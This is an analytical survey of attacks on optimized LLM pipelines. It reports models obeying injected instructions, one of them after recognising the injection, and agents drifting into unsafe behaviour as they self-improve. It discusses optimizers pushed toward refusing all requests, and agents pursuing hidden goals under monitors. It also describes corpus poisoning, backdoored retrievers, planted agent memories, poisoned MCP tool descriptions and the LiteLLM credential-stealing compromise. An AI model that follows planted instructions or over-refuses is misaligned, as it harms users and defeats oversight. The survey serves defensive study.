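They also added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, which raised the share of replies that endorsed the false answer from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. An engineer or an optimizer could easily add such an instruction, and without a test on poisoned documents, nothing would show that it had made the assistant easier to fool. The effect may differ in larger models.

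Other experiments skip retrieval and put the poisoned text directly in the model's context. When *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) did this with bad security advice, GPT-5.3 repeated the advice in 7 of 15 scenarios and Llama 4 in 14. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) studies security agents and reports that newer models rejected some false claims, often because they had stronger evidence to the contrary. Retrieval often wasn't what stopped the attacks. The shop's assistant would still be exposed, because its answering model has no independent way to check whether a goodwill programme exists.

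Retrieval was a bigger obstacle in Thornton's own tests on 67,941 security discussions. The attack needed two documents to be retrieved together, which happened in 19 of 50 attempts. Only three of those 19 attempts also kept the documents out of the results for ordinary questions. Adding a keyword search reduced the 19 to zero, but attacks designed for the combined search still got both documents retrieved 20% to 44% of the time. Retrieval also depends on the subject of the request. *Hidden in Memory* reports that memories an agent writes itself were retrieved 94% to 98% of the time when a request to act was close to the attacker's goal and 13% to 18% of the time when it wasn't.

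A poisoned document can also do harm by pushing a genuine document out of the top *k*, even if its own content doesn't influence the model. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures this effect separately.

### A retriever with a backdoor

Early attacks on the retriever usually also needed a planted document. In a 2024 attack by Clop and Teglia, the retriever returned a document containing a prompt injection when asked about a chosen topic. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026), the attacker publishes a retriever with a backdoor, and a victim downloads it and uses it to search a collection with no planted documents. The victim's agent searches repeatedly, basing each new query on what it has found so far.

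The researchers trained the retriever on 27,500 ordinary examples and 2,752 poisoned ones, in which a trigger word made an irrelevant passage the right result. They tested it on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA. The agent's F1 score, which measures how closely its answers match the correct ones, stayed within two points of the original without the trigger but fell by 19 to 31 points with it. One trigger was a common word, and the score also fell on 90 unaltered questions that contained it.

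In another version, the retriever returned the same harmless encyclopedia article in every search round for at least 99.8% of triggered questions. A third version chose passages that kept the agent searching. At this version's strongest setting, the agent ran 78% to 88% more search rounds and took 80% to 126% longer to answer.

The agent's model and prompts were unmodified, but its later queries went wrong because they built on bad results. The corruption spread from one part to another while the pipeline ran, without any tuning. A hand-tuned pipeline that used the same download would be just as vulnerable.

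Tuning matters more if the shop trains its own retriever, for instance on which help pages customers click, because customers then supply some of the training data. However, one in eleven examples in the experiment was poisoned, a far larger share than one person could contribute at a busy shop.

Further tuning on clean data did not repair the retriever. Xu and colleagues continued training for 5 to 30 passes over 27,500 clean examples, in some runs after deleting 30% of the retriever's connections. The gap between ordinary and triggered HotpotQA questions was still 29 to 30 points. Clean data had not repaired the coding agents that skipped certificate checks either. *RAGuard* (2026) instead trained a retriever to rank poisoned texts low, but this did not meaningfully reduce attack success on a collection from a different field.

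### Planted examples

Some agents store past requests with their solutions and look up the most similar ones before acting. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted false examples in the stores of three agents: one that drove a simulated car, one that answered questions and one that worked with health records. Each example paired a normal request containing a trigger with a harmful action, such as an emergency stop. They chose the trigger so that the embeddings of requests containing it were close to each other and far from those of other requests. Requests with the trigger therefore retrieved the planted examples, while ordinary requests rarely did.

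With fewer than 0.1% of the stored examples poisoned, the agents retrieved a poisoned example 82% of the time and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time, which implies a success rate of about 77% after retrieval. These figures come from the paper's introduction. The abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval rate better than the 63%. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. The attacker needed write access to the store and access to the embedding model to design the trigger, although triggers also worked with other embedding models.

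An optimizer could make this attack easier. If BootstrapFewShot copied a poisoned example into a prompt, the model would read it with every request, so the first factor in the formula would become 1. The attacker also wouldn't need to design a trigger around the embedding model. But a prompt has room for only a few examples, and a developer can read them all. *AgentPoison* did not test an optimizer, so it doesn't show how often one would select a planted example.

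### Tool descriptions

A model chooses a tool by reading its name, description and list of inputs, so whoever writes the description influences the choice. Many applications get this text through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools that run on other people's servers. The application normally gives the model every description before work begins, so a poisoned description reaches the model without having to be retrieved. The only defences are the model's own judgement and any checks made by the software around it.

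Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 45 attacks on 18 models in July 2026. They ran each attack on each model through eleven agent frameworks and through OpenAI's API without a framework. In each test, the user made a harmless request to an agent that had legitimate tools, malicious tools and a file containing a secret. An attack succeeded if the agent called a tool in the way the attacker wanted or contacted the attacker's server.

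The overall attack success rate was 22.9%, but it varied widely by model. It was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5, 38.1% for gpt-oss-120b and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still followed the instruction.

In about half of the 2,113 successes, the model chose a tool from the malicious server and gave it the attacker's address. The secret reached the attacker's server in only 255 cases, but this count understates the danger because the malicious tools were stand-ins that recorded the call without sending anything.

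A poisoned tool can do damage even if the model never chooses it, because its description can lead the model to misuse a legitimate tool. Shaikh and Montaruli cite an earlier study, *MCP-ITP*, which reported an 84.2% success rate for such attacks. That figure isn't directly comparable because, they say, earlier MCP benchmarks counted the calls a model produced without checking what happened when they ran.

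Sometimes the software chooses between tools before the model sees them. In 14 of the 45 attacks, the malicious tool had the same name as a legitimate one. The framework Pydantic AI rejects duplicate names, which helped lower its attack success rate to 16.6%. For five other frameworks, including DSPy, the researchers' test code kept the malicious version, which probably raised their attack success rates somewhat.

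Otherwise the frameworks made little difference. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of the twelve set-ups, and DSPy's rate of 25.2% was almost the same as the 25.3% without any framework. None of them checked descriptions for planted instructions. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a much wider range for seven finished applications, from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for the code editor Cursor. That study tried only four kinds of attack, and finished applications may differ in their models and permission rules as well as in how they handle descriptions.

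These tests used descriptions as the servers supplied them, but optimizers such as MIPROv2 and GEPA sometimes rewrite descriptions. The rewriting might remove a planted sentence, or it might turn the sentence into one of the agent's own instructions, which would remain after the developer disconnected the malicious server. Shaikh and Montaruli tested neither possibility.

### Does joint tuning spread a fault?

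Suppose some of the shop's training answers are false and approve refunds without a photo. If the shop trains the answering model on them by itself, the retriever doesn't change. Some retrievers, however, learn together with the model that writes the answer. *AgentPoison* names REALM and ORQA as systems of this type. In a simple version, the probability of producing the training answer *y* to request *x* is

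$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

where *z* is a document and *p*(*z*|*x*) is the probability that the retriever selects it. Training raises or lowers each document's score in proportion to

$$p(z\mid x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x,z)}{p(y\mid x)}-1\right)$$

so a document gains when it makes the training answer more likely than average.

Suppose the retriever selects the attacker's ticket 10% of the time. The model approves the refund with probability 0.8 when it sees the ticket and 0.2 when it sees any other document, for an average of 0.26. A false training answer that approves the refund then raises the ticket's score by 0.21, so the answering model's bad data also affects the retriever.

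Correct training answers lower the ticket's score. If the correct answer is to ask for a photo, and the model gives that answer with probability 0.2 after reading the ticket and 0.8 otherwise, the score falls by 0.07. From this starting point, the score would rise overall only if false answers made up more than about a quarter of the training answers to such complaints. Joint training can therefore spread a correction as well as a fault. A retriever trained separately, on pairs of questions and relevant pages, would receive neither signal.

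Most of the optimizers described earlier work on text and don't train the retriever, but they could produce similar effects by changing prompts. With TextGrad, a false reference answer could change the rewriter's prompt, and a correct one could remove a bad instruction from it.

None of the experiments described so far isolates this effect. In *RAGLeak* (2026), the attacker trains only the answering model, so that a trigger makes it reveal retrieved passages in encoded form. Xu and colleagues corrupt only the retriever. In *Joint-GCG*, "joint" refers to how the attacker designs the poison, and nobody tunes the victim's pipeline. *AgentPoison* adds its examples after the retriever is trained. The survey by Chen and colleagues represents an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow as one state that changes in a single loop. This describes joint tuning well, but the survey doesn't measure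 whether corruption spreads from one part to another.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would give the same poisoned tickets to four versions of the support assistant: one left untuned, one tuned by hand by an engineer, one with each part tuned separately by an optimizer, and one with all the parts tuned together by an optimizer. Each version would need a matching copy given clean tickets, because tuning can change an assistant's behaviour without any attack. The researchers would measure every part as well as the final result.

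| Part | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Query rewriter | How often its queries contain the planted phrase |
| Retriever | How often the poisoned ticket is in the top five for a fixed set of queries |
| Answering model | How often it endorses the false refund policy when testers show it the ticket |
| Tool descriptions | How often the model calls the refund tool wrongly when the ticket is absent |
| Whole assistant | How often it pays an improper refund |

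For each measurement, the extra harm from joint tuning would be

$$(J_{\text{poisoned}}-J_{\text{clean}})-(S_{\text{poisoned}}-S_{\text{clean}})$$

where *J* is the rate under joint tuning and *S* the rate under separate tuning. A positive result for the rewriter would mean that joint tuning had carried corruption into its prompt that separate tuning kept out.

Separate tuning needs a score for each part, and the poison must be able to affect those scores too. Otherwise separate tuning would look safer simply because its scores were clean. Both methods should use the same number of training requests and model calls.

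The researchers could locate the fault by moving one tuned part at a time into the untuned assistant. If the rewriter still added the planted phrase there, the corruption would be in its prompt, and if it didn't, the phrase would depend on the other tuned parts. They could then delete the poisoned tickets and tune again to see whether joint tuning also makes the corruption last longer.

Each version would need several tuning runs because results can vary so much between runs. Ten runs tested on 100 requests each would be more informative than one run tested on 1,000. At DSPy's estimated price for a simple run, the tuning would cost a few hundred dollars at most.

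## Experiments on whether optimization itself weakens or strengthens a pipeline

An optimizer could make the shop's assistant easier or harder to defraud even if every ticket it learned from were genuine. Researchers have looked for both effects by tuning a system without tampering and then attacking or checking the result.

### A DSPy agent before and after tuning

The most direct test is a June 2026 blog post, Ahamed's *Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?* Ahamed, who co-founded a company that builds AI for cybersecurity, used GPT-4o mini to run an agent that works with a simulated office's email, calendar and files. The tasks and attacks came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants instructions in the content an agent reads. Three DSPy optimizers tuned the agent on about 100 model-written questions about the same office. They scored the agent only on correct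 answers, and the questions included no attacks. Each comparison then used five user tasks and one malicious goal.

The first version of the post ranked BootstrapFewShot as the most secure optimizer and GEPA as the least, based on a single run. Ahamed then repeated the experiment with two more random seeds and added a correction at the top of the post. Averaged over the three runs, BootstrapFewShot did worst on the harder of two attacks. Its agent resisted 60% of attempts, compared with 73% for both MIPROv2 and GEPA and 80% for the untuned agent. Ahamed withdrew the ranking but still called it suggestive that all three tuned agents scored below the untuned one.

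Three runs of five tasks make 15 attempts per agent, so the untuned agent resisted 12 and the tuned agents resisted 11, 11 and 9. If tuning had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between 12 and 9 would still appear about 40% of the time.

The 80% is also hard to interpret because the untuned agent didn't complete a single task. It called the wrong tool, called the right one with the wrong arguments, or failed to find the answer in the result. An injection succeeds only if the agent gets far enough to read it and is competent enough to carry it out:

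$$P(\text{attack succeeds})=P(\text{reads it})\times P(\text{obeys}\mid\text{reads})\times P(\text{carries it out}\mid\text{obeys})$$

Suppose the untuned agent reads the planted text in 40% of runs, obeys it half the time and always succeeds in carrying it out. It then resists 80% of attacks. If tuning teaches the agent to open the right email, so that it reads the text in 80% of runs, it resists only 60%, even though it still obeys just half the time when it reads the text. Ahamed's own explanation is that tuning fits the prompt too closely to its training questions. The data are consistent with both explanations.

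But a more competent agent wasn't always easier to attack. On the simpler injection, BootstrapFewShot raised the share of completed tasks from 0% to 60%, and every attack still failed.

A handwritten prompt that completed about 60% of the tasks would be a much better baseline, but the test didn't include one. Ahamed planned a larger run with about 20 tasks per comparison, four attacks and all four AgentDojo environments. No results from it appear to be public as of December 2026.

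### Safety lost through ordinary self-improvement

Agents that learn from their own work can become less safe even without an attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this misevolution. It reports that safety training lost some of its effect as agents accumulated memories, and that agents introduced security flaws when they built and reused tools. These problems also affected agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time.

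The shop's assistant could change in the same way. If it keeps notes on conversations that customers rated highly, many of which ended in a refund, it may conclude that paying refunds is good service, even if no customer lied. A held-out test of honest complaints wouldn't reveal the problem, because those customers are owed a refund anyway. An optimizer that tunes a prompt once and then stops has fewer chances to drift like this than an agent that updates its memory after every session.

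*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) allows a rough comparison of several optimizers. Its safety tests pair requests that are dangerous for a particular user with similar requests that are harmless for most people. For example, a user with hepatitis asks an agent to buy a bottle of tequila. Half the score comes from refusing the dangerous requests and half from helping with the harmless ones, so an assistant that refuses everything gets 0.5. The scores below are averages over three sets of such requests and 12 models.

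| Method | Safety score |
|---|---|
| OPRO, which writes new prompts from a list of old ones and their scores | 0.573 |
| APE, which writes variations on the best prompts so far | 0.637 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.641 |
| Untuned prompt | 0.642 |
| GEPA | 0.669 |
| TextGrad | 0.747 |
| MoMHa, which rewrites the harness and rewards accuracy, safety and low cost | 0.781 |

Only OPRO scored clearly below the untuned prompt, so the table doesn't support the idea that tuning generally erodes safety. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of tuning for accuracy alone. Mukherjee and Tanjim say that earlier optimizers almost entirely ignore safety, yet the TextGrad prompt they print for these tests begins by describing the model as a safety-aware assistant. TextGrad therefore seems to have optimized its prompt on the safety tasks themselves, and the other optimizers may have done the same.

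The paper's main comparison has a similar problem. Mukherjee and Tanjim report that safety rose from 0.569 under Meta-Harness, an earlier optimizer that rewrites harness code for accuracy alone, to 0.781 under MoMHa. They attribute the whole gain to MoMHa's additional goals. According to their appendix, however, Meta-Harness never ran a search on the safety tests, and 0.569 is the score of a ready-made harness they supplied instead. The gap shows that MoMHa's search improved on that harness, but not that optimizing for accuracy reduced safety.

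### Why rewarding only blocked attacks produces refusal

If the shop scores its assistant only on the share of fraudulent refund requests it refuses, an assistant that refuses every request gets a perfect score. One that pays honest customers will occasionally pay a dishonest one too, which lowers its score. Optimizing for this score therefore tends to push the assistant towards refusing everyone.

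Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) make this argument about agents in general in *EvoSafeHarness*, and their results show how such a score could distort the choice between two defences. Injection attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time against Progent, a handmade defence that limits what an agent may do with its tools, and 7.4% of the time against a harness from their own optimizer. A score that counted only blocked injections would therefore rank Progent higher. But the agents completed only 56.4% of ordinary tasks with Progent, compared with 79.8% with the tuned harness. If the score is the task completion rate minus the attack success rate, the tuned harness gets 72.4, Progent gets 50.1, and an agent that refuses everything gets zero.

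Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HARDE*, use a stricter measure called Safe Success:

$$\mathrm{SS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-a_i)\,u_i$$

For each of *N* tasks, *a* is 1 if the attack succeeded and *u* is 1 if the agent completed the user's task. The agent gets credit only when it completes the task and the attack fails in the same run. Ahamed's untuned agent would score zero on this measure, even though it resisted 80% of the harder attacks.

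The need for such a measure is clearest on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of long tasks in which the attacker gives the agent a hidden second goal. Liu and colleagues added an untuned monitor, a model that checked every action before the agent took it. The monitor stopped every attack, but the agent finished at most 28% of its tasks, down from 42% with no monitor.

### Tuning a harness for security

In EvoSafeHarness, a language model called the Designer writes security policies in plain language, along with code that enforces them. The code can block a tool call even if the agent's model decides to make it. A second model reviews the draft without seeing the test tasks, and a staged test then scores the agent separately on useful work, harmful requests from users and injected instructions. Another model summarizes the failures for the Designer's next attempt.

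Li and colleagues ran this search 15 times, once for each combination of five models and three kinds of work (file handling, finance and telecom customer service). They tested each finished harness on tasks not used in the search.

| Average over 15 combinations (%) | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful user requests that succeeded | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.1 | 50.9 | 40.4 |
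| CaMeL | 69.7 | 44.3 | 31.1 |
| DRIFT | 77.1 | 49.3 | 35.2 |
| Progent | 56.4 | 14.7 | 6.3 |
| EvoSafeHarness | 79.8 | 12.6 | 7.4 |

Tuned harnesses reduced useful work by only 3.3 points on average, but the reduction varied. Qwen3.7-plus completed 87% of file tasks without a defence and 70% with its tuned harness. Protection also varied. DeepSeek V4-Flash still carried out 74% of harmful requests about files, down from 94%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had little room for improvement because only 7.6% of injections succeeded against it without any defence.

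The researchers adapted each of the handmade defences, CaMeL, DRIFT and Progent, to the benchmark once and used it unchanged everywhere, while EvoSafeHarness ran a new search for every combination. An engineer who adjusted Progent to each model and each kind of work might have closed much of the gap, so the table doesn't establish that automated tuning beats hand work.

The search also removed defences. In one telecom harness, the optimizer deleted a general safety policy. The policy had reduced the share of completed tasks by 10 points and stopped no attacks that more specific checks didn't also stop. Lin and colleagues warn about this kind of deletion, but here the test included attacks, so it could show that the policy was redundant. If the score had measured only useful work, deleting a policy that did stop attacks could have raised it in the same way.

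HARDE tunes three parts of a harness: a trigger that selects which actions to check, a monitor that checks them, and feedback that helps the agent continue after the harness blocks an action. It changes one part at a time to isolate the effect of each change. On SHADE-Arena, the share of attacks that failed rose from 39% to 98%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 42% to 50%. Safe Success therefore rose from 16% to 50%, although only 14 cases remained for the final test. Without the feedback, Safe Success fell to 15%, lower than with no defence. On the larger benchmark Agent-SafetyBench, Safe Success rose less, from 63% to 76%, and the share of tasks completed fell by about two percentage points.

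Two other projects report similar results. *AegisLLM*, from the University of Maryland and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, splits defence among four agents and tunes their prompts with optimizers such as DSPy's. The paper reports much better resistance to attacks without making the system less useful, but attributes this to the additional agents as well as the tuning. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes HARD, which revises an agent's defences after each failure. HARD's defences outperformed handmade ones and preserved performance on harmless tasks.

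### When a security goal isn't enough

Including security in a general-purpose optimizer's score does not guarantee a good defence. Li and colleagues gave Meta-Harness a safety score and used it to search for a harness for the model GLM-5.2 on Agent-SafetyBench. On new tasks, its best harness scored 47.3, measured as tasks completed minus attacks that succeeded. The same model with no defence scored 52.0, so the search had made the agent worse overall. EvoSafeHarness reached 61.9 on the same measure.

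Liu and colleagues saw something similar with AgentDyn, a benchmark of injected instructions. Meta-Harness stopped every attack, but the agent completed 81% of its tasks instead of 93%. Safe Success fell from 82% to 81%, even though the search optimized for it. Some of the harnesses' improvement on the search tasks didn't carry over to new ones.

One reason is that an optimizer can overfit to the attacks in its search set. If every attack in the set tries to copy the same file, a rule that protects that filename will stop them all, but an attacker can defeat it by choosing another file. The second model in EvoSafeHarness checks for such rules. When Li and colleagues removed it, the chosen harnesses did as well as before or better on the search tasks but lost 19.5 points on average on new ones, including 31 points on file tasks.

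An attacker who studies a defence can get past it more often. Li and colleagues had a language model attack one finished harness, revising each failed attack after reading how the agent had responded. The attack success rate rose from 10.7% to 17.9% over 16 attempts per task. The moderate increase is a good sign for this harness, but the researchers tested only one model and one automated attack method. Most of the other results come from fixed sets of attacks, which can't show how a defence holds up once attackers adapt to it.

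### Tuned prompts against handwritten ones

Two studies compare an optimizer's prompt with a security-conscious handwritten one, which is close to the comparison between the shop's tuned and hand-tuned assistants.

In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected ordinary programming requests that tend to produce insecure code and used the optimizer GEPA to tune the system prompt so that coding models would write safer programs. The optimizer received a reward whenever Semgrep, a program that scans code for known weaknesses, found nothing wrong. With handwritten prompts, one asking for secure code and another naming the weaknesses under test, the models still wrote code that passed its tests but contained a weakness more than 13% of the time. GEPA's prompts cut the rate of weaknesses by up to 48%, while the share of programs that passed their tests hardly changed.

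A one-sided reward creates a risk of refusal, but this result shows that refusal isn't guaranteed. The reward covered only security, so a prompt that made the models write almost nothing would have maximized it. GEPA didn't produce one, perhaps because its search was short and it received the type and line number of each weakness, which made a specific fix the obvious edit.

The tuned prompts also helped on 203 requests from developers' real sessions with coding agents, which GEPA had never seen. However, Semgrep supplied both the reward and the final measurement, so the prompts may have partly taught the models to avoid whatever Semgrep recognizes. The study tested for flaws in the code that models write, not for whether the models could be hijacked. A coding assistant could write safer programs and still obey an instruction hidden in a web page.

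*Securing Multi-Agent GIS Systems* (Gao, Kotta et al., 2026) tested a commercial assistant that helps customers find satellite images and other map data. The assistant has several agents, and its developers had already written their prompts with security in mind. The researchers used BootstrapFewShot to add examples of attacks to these prompts. A language model played eight kinds of attacker, adapting to the assistant's replies over up to three messages. Each kind of attacker made 100 attempts before this tuning and 100 after.

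| Attacker's aim | Success before tuning (%) | Success after tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the prompt and internal addresses | 0 | 0 |
| Obtain passwords and access keys | 0 | 0 |
| Get help with unrelated topics | 77 | 66 |
| Draw the assistant into casual chat | 12 | 10 |
| Push it into matching competitors' prices | 39 | 39 |
| Make it recommend products that don't exist | 29 | 31 |
| Get recommendations without giving a location | 21 | 22 |
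| Make it abandon its required output format | 1 | 0 |

The handwritten prompts already stopped the most serious attacks, and tuning made a noticeable difference to only one of the others, whose attack rate fell from 77% to 66%. A fall that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so one such result among eight comparisons isn't surprising. That attack's aim, such as getting a recipe from a map assistant, is also one of the least harmful. Gao and colleagues say that tuning did not reduce the assistant's performance, but they report only attack rates.

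Tuning seemed more useful when the handwritten prompt was worse. After the researchers deleted the prompt's explicit prohibitions, requests for unrelated help still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Adding the examples then reduced the success rate to 60%, which was lower than the rate with the full handwritten prompt. An optimizer might help most where nobody has thought much about security, although this evidence too comes from a single kind of attack.

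### What the optimizer is told to maximize

Some developers treat security as a requirement instead of one goal among several. *SAPO* (Boateng, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) has one agent write prompts, a second test their security, a third measure accuracy and a fourth criticize the results. The system favours prompts that reach a minimum security score. On six sets of reasoning and language tasks, it achieved perfect security scores on HarmBench's harmful requests and accuracy at least 2.6% higher than optimizers with a single goal. The two goals probably conflicted little here, because a model can easily tell a logic puzzle from a request for help with a crime. They may conflict more in tasks such as handling refunds, where fraudulent requests look much like honest ones.

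| Study | What the optimizer rewarded or learned from | Change in security | Change in useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahamed | Correct answers | Harder attacks resisted: 80% to 60–73% | Tasks completed: from 0% to 60% at best on the simpler attack |
| Boateng and colleagues | Accuracy, with a minimum for security | Perfect score on HarmBench | At least 2.6% more accurate than single-goal optimizers |
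| Li and colleagues | Tasks completed and attacks stopped | Successful injections: 40% to 7% | Tasks completed: 83% to 80% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tasks completed while the attack fails | SHADE-Arena attacks stopped: 39% to 98% | Tasks completed: 42% to 50% |
| Einstein and colleagues | Code in which a scanner finds no weakness | Weaknesses cut by up to 48% | Tests passed: about the same |
| Gao and colleagues | Examples of attacks | One kind of attack down 11 points, little change in seven | No figures |

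The optimizer's objective seems to matter more than optimization itself. Security fell in only one row, which is also the only one where the optimizer had no information about security. The choice of optimizer doesn't explain this, because GEPA was used in both the first row and *SecureForge*, and BootstrapFewShot in both the first row and the map assistant test. Each method was associated with lower security in one study and equal or better security in another, although Ahamed's differences could easily be due to chance, as could most of those for the map assistant.

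These studies also differ in their models, tasks and attacks, so a stronger test would change only the reward. Zhao and colleagues did this in their poisoning experiments. When they switched an untampered score from helpfulness to correctness, a slight fall in harmful replies became an 18-point rise. Mukherjee and Tanjim tested MoMHa's reward with and without a penalty for long outputs, which reflects the cost of running a model. Accuracy at finding names in text was 56% with the penalty and 69% without it. Removing the penalty also lowered the safety score from 0.781 to 0.748, although the penalty has nothing to do with safety. A difference of a few points between two searches may just be noise.

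None of these studies tuned the same pipeline once for accuracy alone and once for both accuracy and security, then tested both versions against an adaptive attacker. Until a study does, the claim that the choice of objective matters is supported only by a consistent pattern and a plausible mechanism.

An optimizer can also weaken security when a single score combines the two goals. Suppose the shop adds ten fraudulent requests to its 50 ordinary ones and scores each prompt by its overall share of correct decisions. The old prompt gets 31 ordinary requests right and refuses all ten frauds, for a total of 41 out of 60. A new prompt gets 36 ordinary requests right but pays two of the frauds, for a total of 44. The optimizer would keep the new prompt even though it makes the assistant easier to defraud. A separate safety check like DoorDash's would have rejected it.

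## Case reports: compromised packages, extensions and skills

In the experiments so far, attackers targeted pipelines through what they read, such as requests, scores, web pages and documents. A supply-chain compromise reaches its victims through software, data or skills that they obtain from others. In 2026, attackers twice compromised LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI applications use to call language models. DSPy, the framework behind several of the optimizers described above, depended on LiteLLM.

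LiteLLM lets a program call models from many companies through one interface, and it handles the secret key the program needs for each company. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), from Mozilla.ai, which makes a rival package, reports that LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month and argues that such packages are attractive targets because they hold so many keys.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

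The attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for known weaknesses. Snyk, a security vendor, reports in *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* that on March 19, 2026, attackers pointed the version labels of a Trivy component to a malicious release. Four days later, an attack on a second security scanner, KICS, involved the same attackers' servers.

On March 24, LiteLLM's build system, which automatically tests and publishes new versions, downloaded and ran Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the build system didn't specify a version of Trivy, so it accepted the compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, which contained long-lasting credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy, a scanner that only needed to read code, could therefore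 also read those credentials.

The attackers used the stolen credential to upload two malicious releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python developers install packages. They bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process, and the source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a developer who checked only that code would have found nothing wrong.

Snyk places the theft in GitHub Actions, but the maintainers, Dholakia and Jaff, say that everything ran on CircleCI, another build service. They are probably right about their own system, and the sequence of events is the same either way.

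### What the malicious releases did

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file that runs LiteLLM's server. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python runs every time it starts, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). With that version, any Python program started in the same environment would set off the theft, even if it didn't use LiteLLM.

In *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, Schaumann (2026) reproduces the full official advisory, which gives the longest list of what the code looked for. The code searched files and environment variables for credentials to cloud accounts, databases and code repositories, and collected command histories and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. It sent everything to an address that looked like LiteLLM's own.

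The code also installed a service that was disguised as system telemetry and contacted another address for instructions. The attackers could therefore have run other programs on the machine even after the owner had removed LiteLLM. The advisory doesn't report what instructions, if any, the service received.

A bug in the attackers' malware exposed the attack by crashing a machine. FutureSearch, the research firm that first reported the problem to PyPI, published running updates in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). At 13:03 UTC, the firm noted that the owner's account had closed the public discussion of the problem and that hundreds of bots were filling it with spam. Mozilla.ai suggests that the theft might have continued for days or weeks without the crash.

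### How long the releases were available

Published estimates of the exposure range from 40 minutes to more than five hours, mostly because they measure different things.

| Source | Period on March 24 (UTC) | What the period covers |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | From 10:39, about 40 minutes | Upload until PyPI blocked downloads |
| Willison, citing Daniel Hnyk | 46 minutes | Time the releases were live on PyPI |
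| NHS Digital | 10:39 to 13:38 | Upload until PyPI blocked downloads |
| LiteLLM's advice to users | 10:39 to 16:00 | Installations that users should check |

The first two figures are close enough that they could refer to the same event. The 16:00 limit matches the time by which Dholakia and Jaff say LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the releases. The only remaining conflict is over when PyPI blocked the packages. NHS Digital (2026) says this happened at 13:38, more than two hours later than the maintainers say.

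The shorter period seems better supported, since the maintainers' account fits an independent analysis of PyPI's download data. But a company deciding whether to replace its passwords should assume the longest one, because its own store of downloaded packages could have kept supplying a malicious release after PyPI stopped.

### How many systems installed them

*LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads of the two malicious releases in 46 minutes. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which did not restrict versions in a way that would have excluded those releases.

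Download counts are a poor measure of how many victims a compromised package has. One automated build can download the same package many times, and a mirror can copy it without running it, so the count can be too high. It can also be too low, because a company might download a package once and then copy it to hundreds of machines.

OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives a later estimate of 434,000 software pipelines, nine times the number of downloads. These pipelines are automated systems for building and releasing software, not AI pipelines. Both figures could be right if many pipelines shared each download, or if the larger one includes systems that used LiteLLM but never installed the bad versions. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and says it doesn't represent its official views, so I give Hnyk's count more weight.

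### How DSPy depended on LiteLLM

DSPy used LiteLLM to call models, so installing DSPy also installed LiteLLM. On March 24, the maker of Prodigy, a tool for labelling training data, warned users of the tool's company plugins because the plugins depended on DSPy. Someone who installed them that day could have had passwords stolen because a scanner three steps further back in the chain had been compromised. The company found no installations in its download logs for the affected period and believes that none of its users were affected.

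It is unclear whether a new installation of DSPy that morning would have received a malicious LiteLLM release. The current DSPy version was 3.1.3, from February 5, according to the release history in Khattab (2026), *dspy 3.2.1*. In the release notes for version 3.2.1, published on May 5, the maintainers report removing an upper limit on the LiteLLM version, so they must have set one earlier. If version 3.1.3 already had a limit below 1.82.7, new installations were safe. If the maintainers added the limit in version 3.2.0 on April 21, perhaps because of the attack, it came too late for anyone who had installed DSPy in March.

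After May 5, DSPy accepted any LiteLLM version from 1.64.0 upwards but required exactly version 0.0.27 of the GEPA optimizer. An ordinary installation of DSPy 3.2.1 could therefore have pulled in a malicious new release of LiteLLM, but not of GEPA.

The maintainers then reduced DSPy's reliance on LiteLLM in stages. In the 3.3.0 beta, DSPy loads LiteLLM only when a program needs it. This would have helped against LiteLLM 1.82.7, whose malicious code ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM, but not against 1.82.8, whose malicious code ran whenever Python started. The beta also removed three other direct dependencies and made a fourth optional, so DSPy users have to trust fewer outside publishers.

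Under DSPy's *Typed LM API migration plan*, LiteLLM was still expected to remain as a fallback in version 3.5, although users might have to install it themselves. But according to the package page for *DSPy* 3.5.0, the framework now calls models through its own bundled software, with no LiteLLM dependency or fallback. The plan gives design reasons for the migration, such as cleaner code and better support for images and tool calls, and doesn't mention the attack. Removing LiteLLM nevertheless closed this route into DSPy.

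### What an optimization run would have exposed

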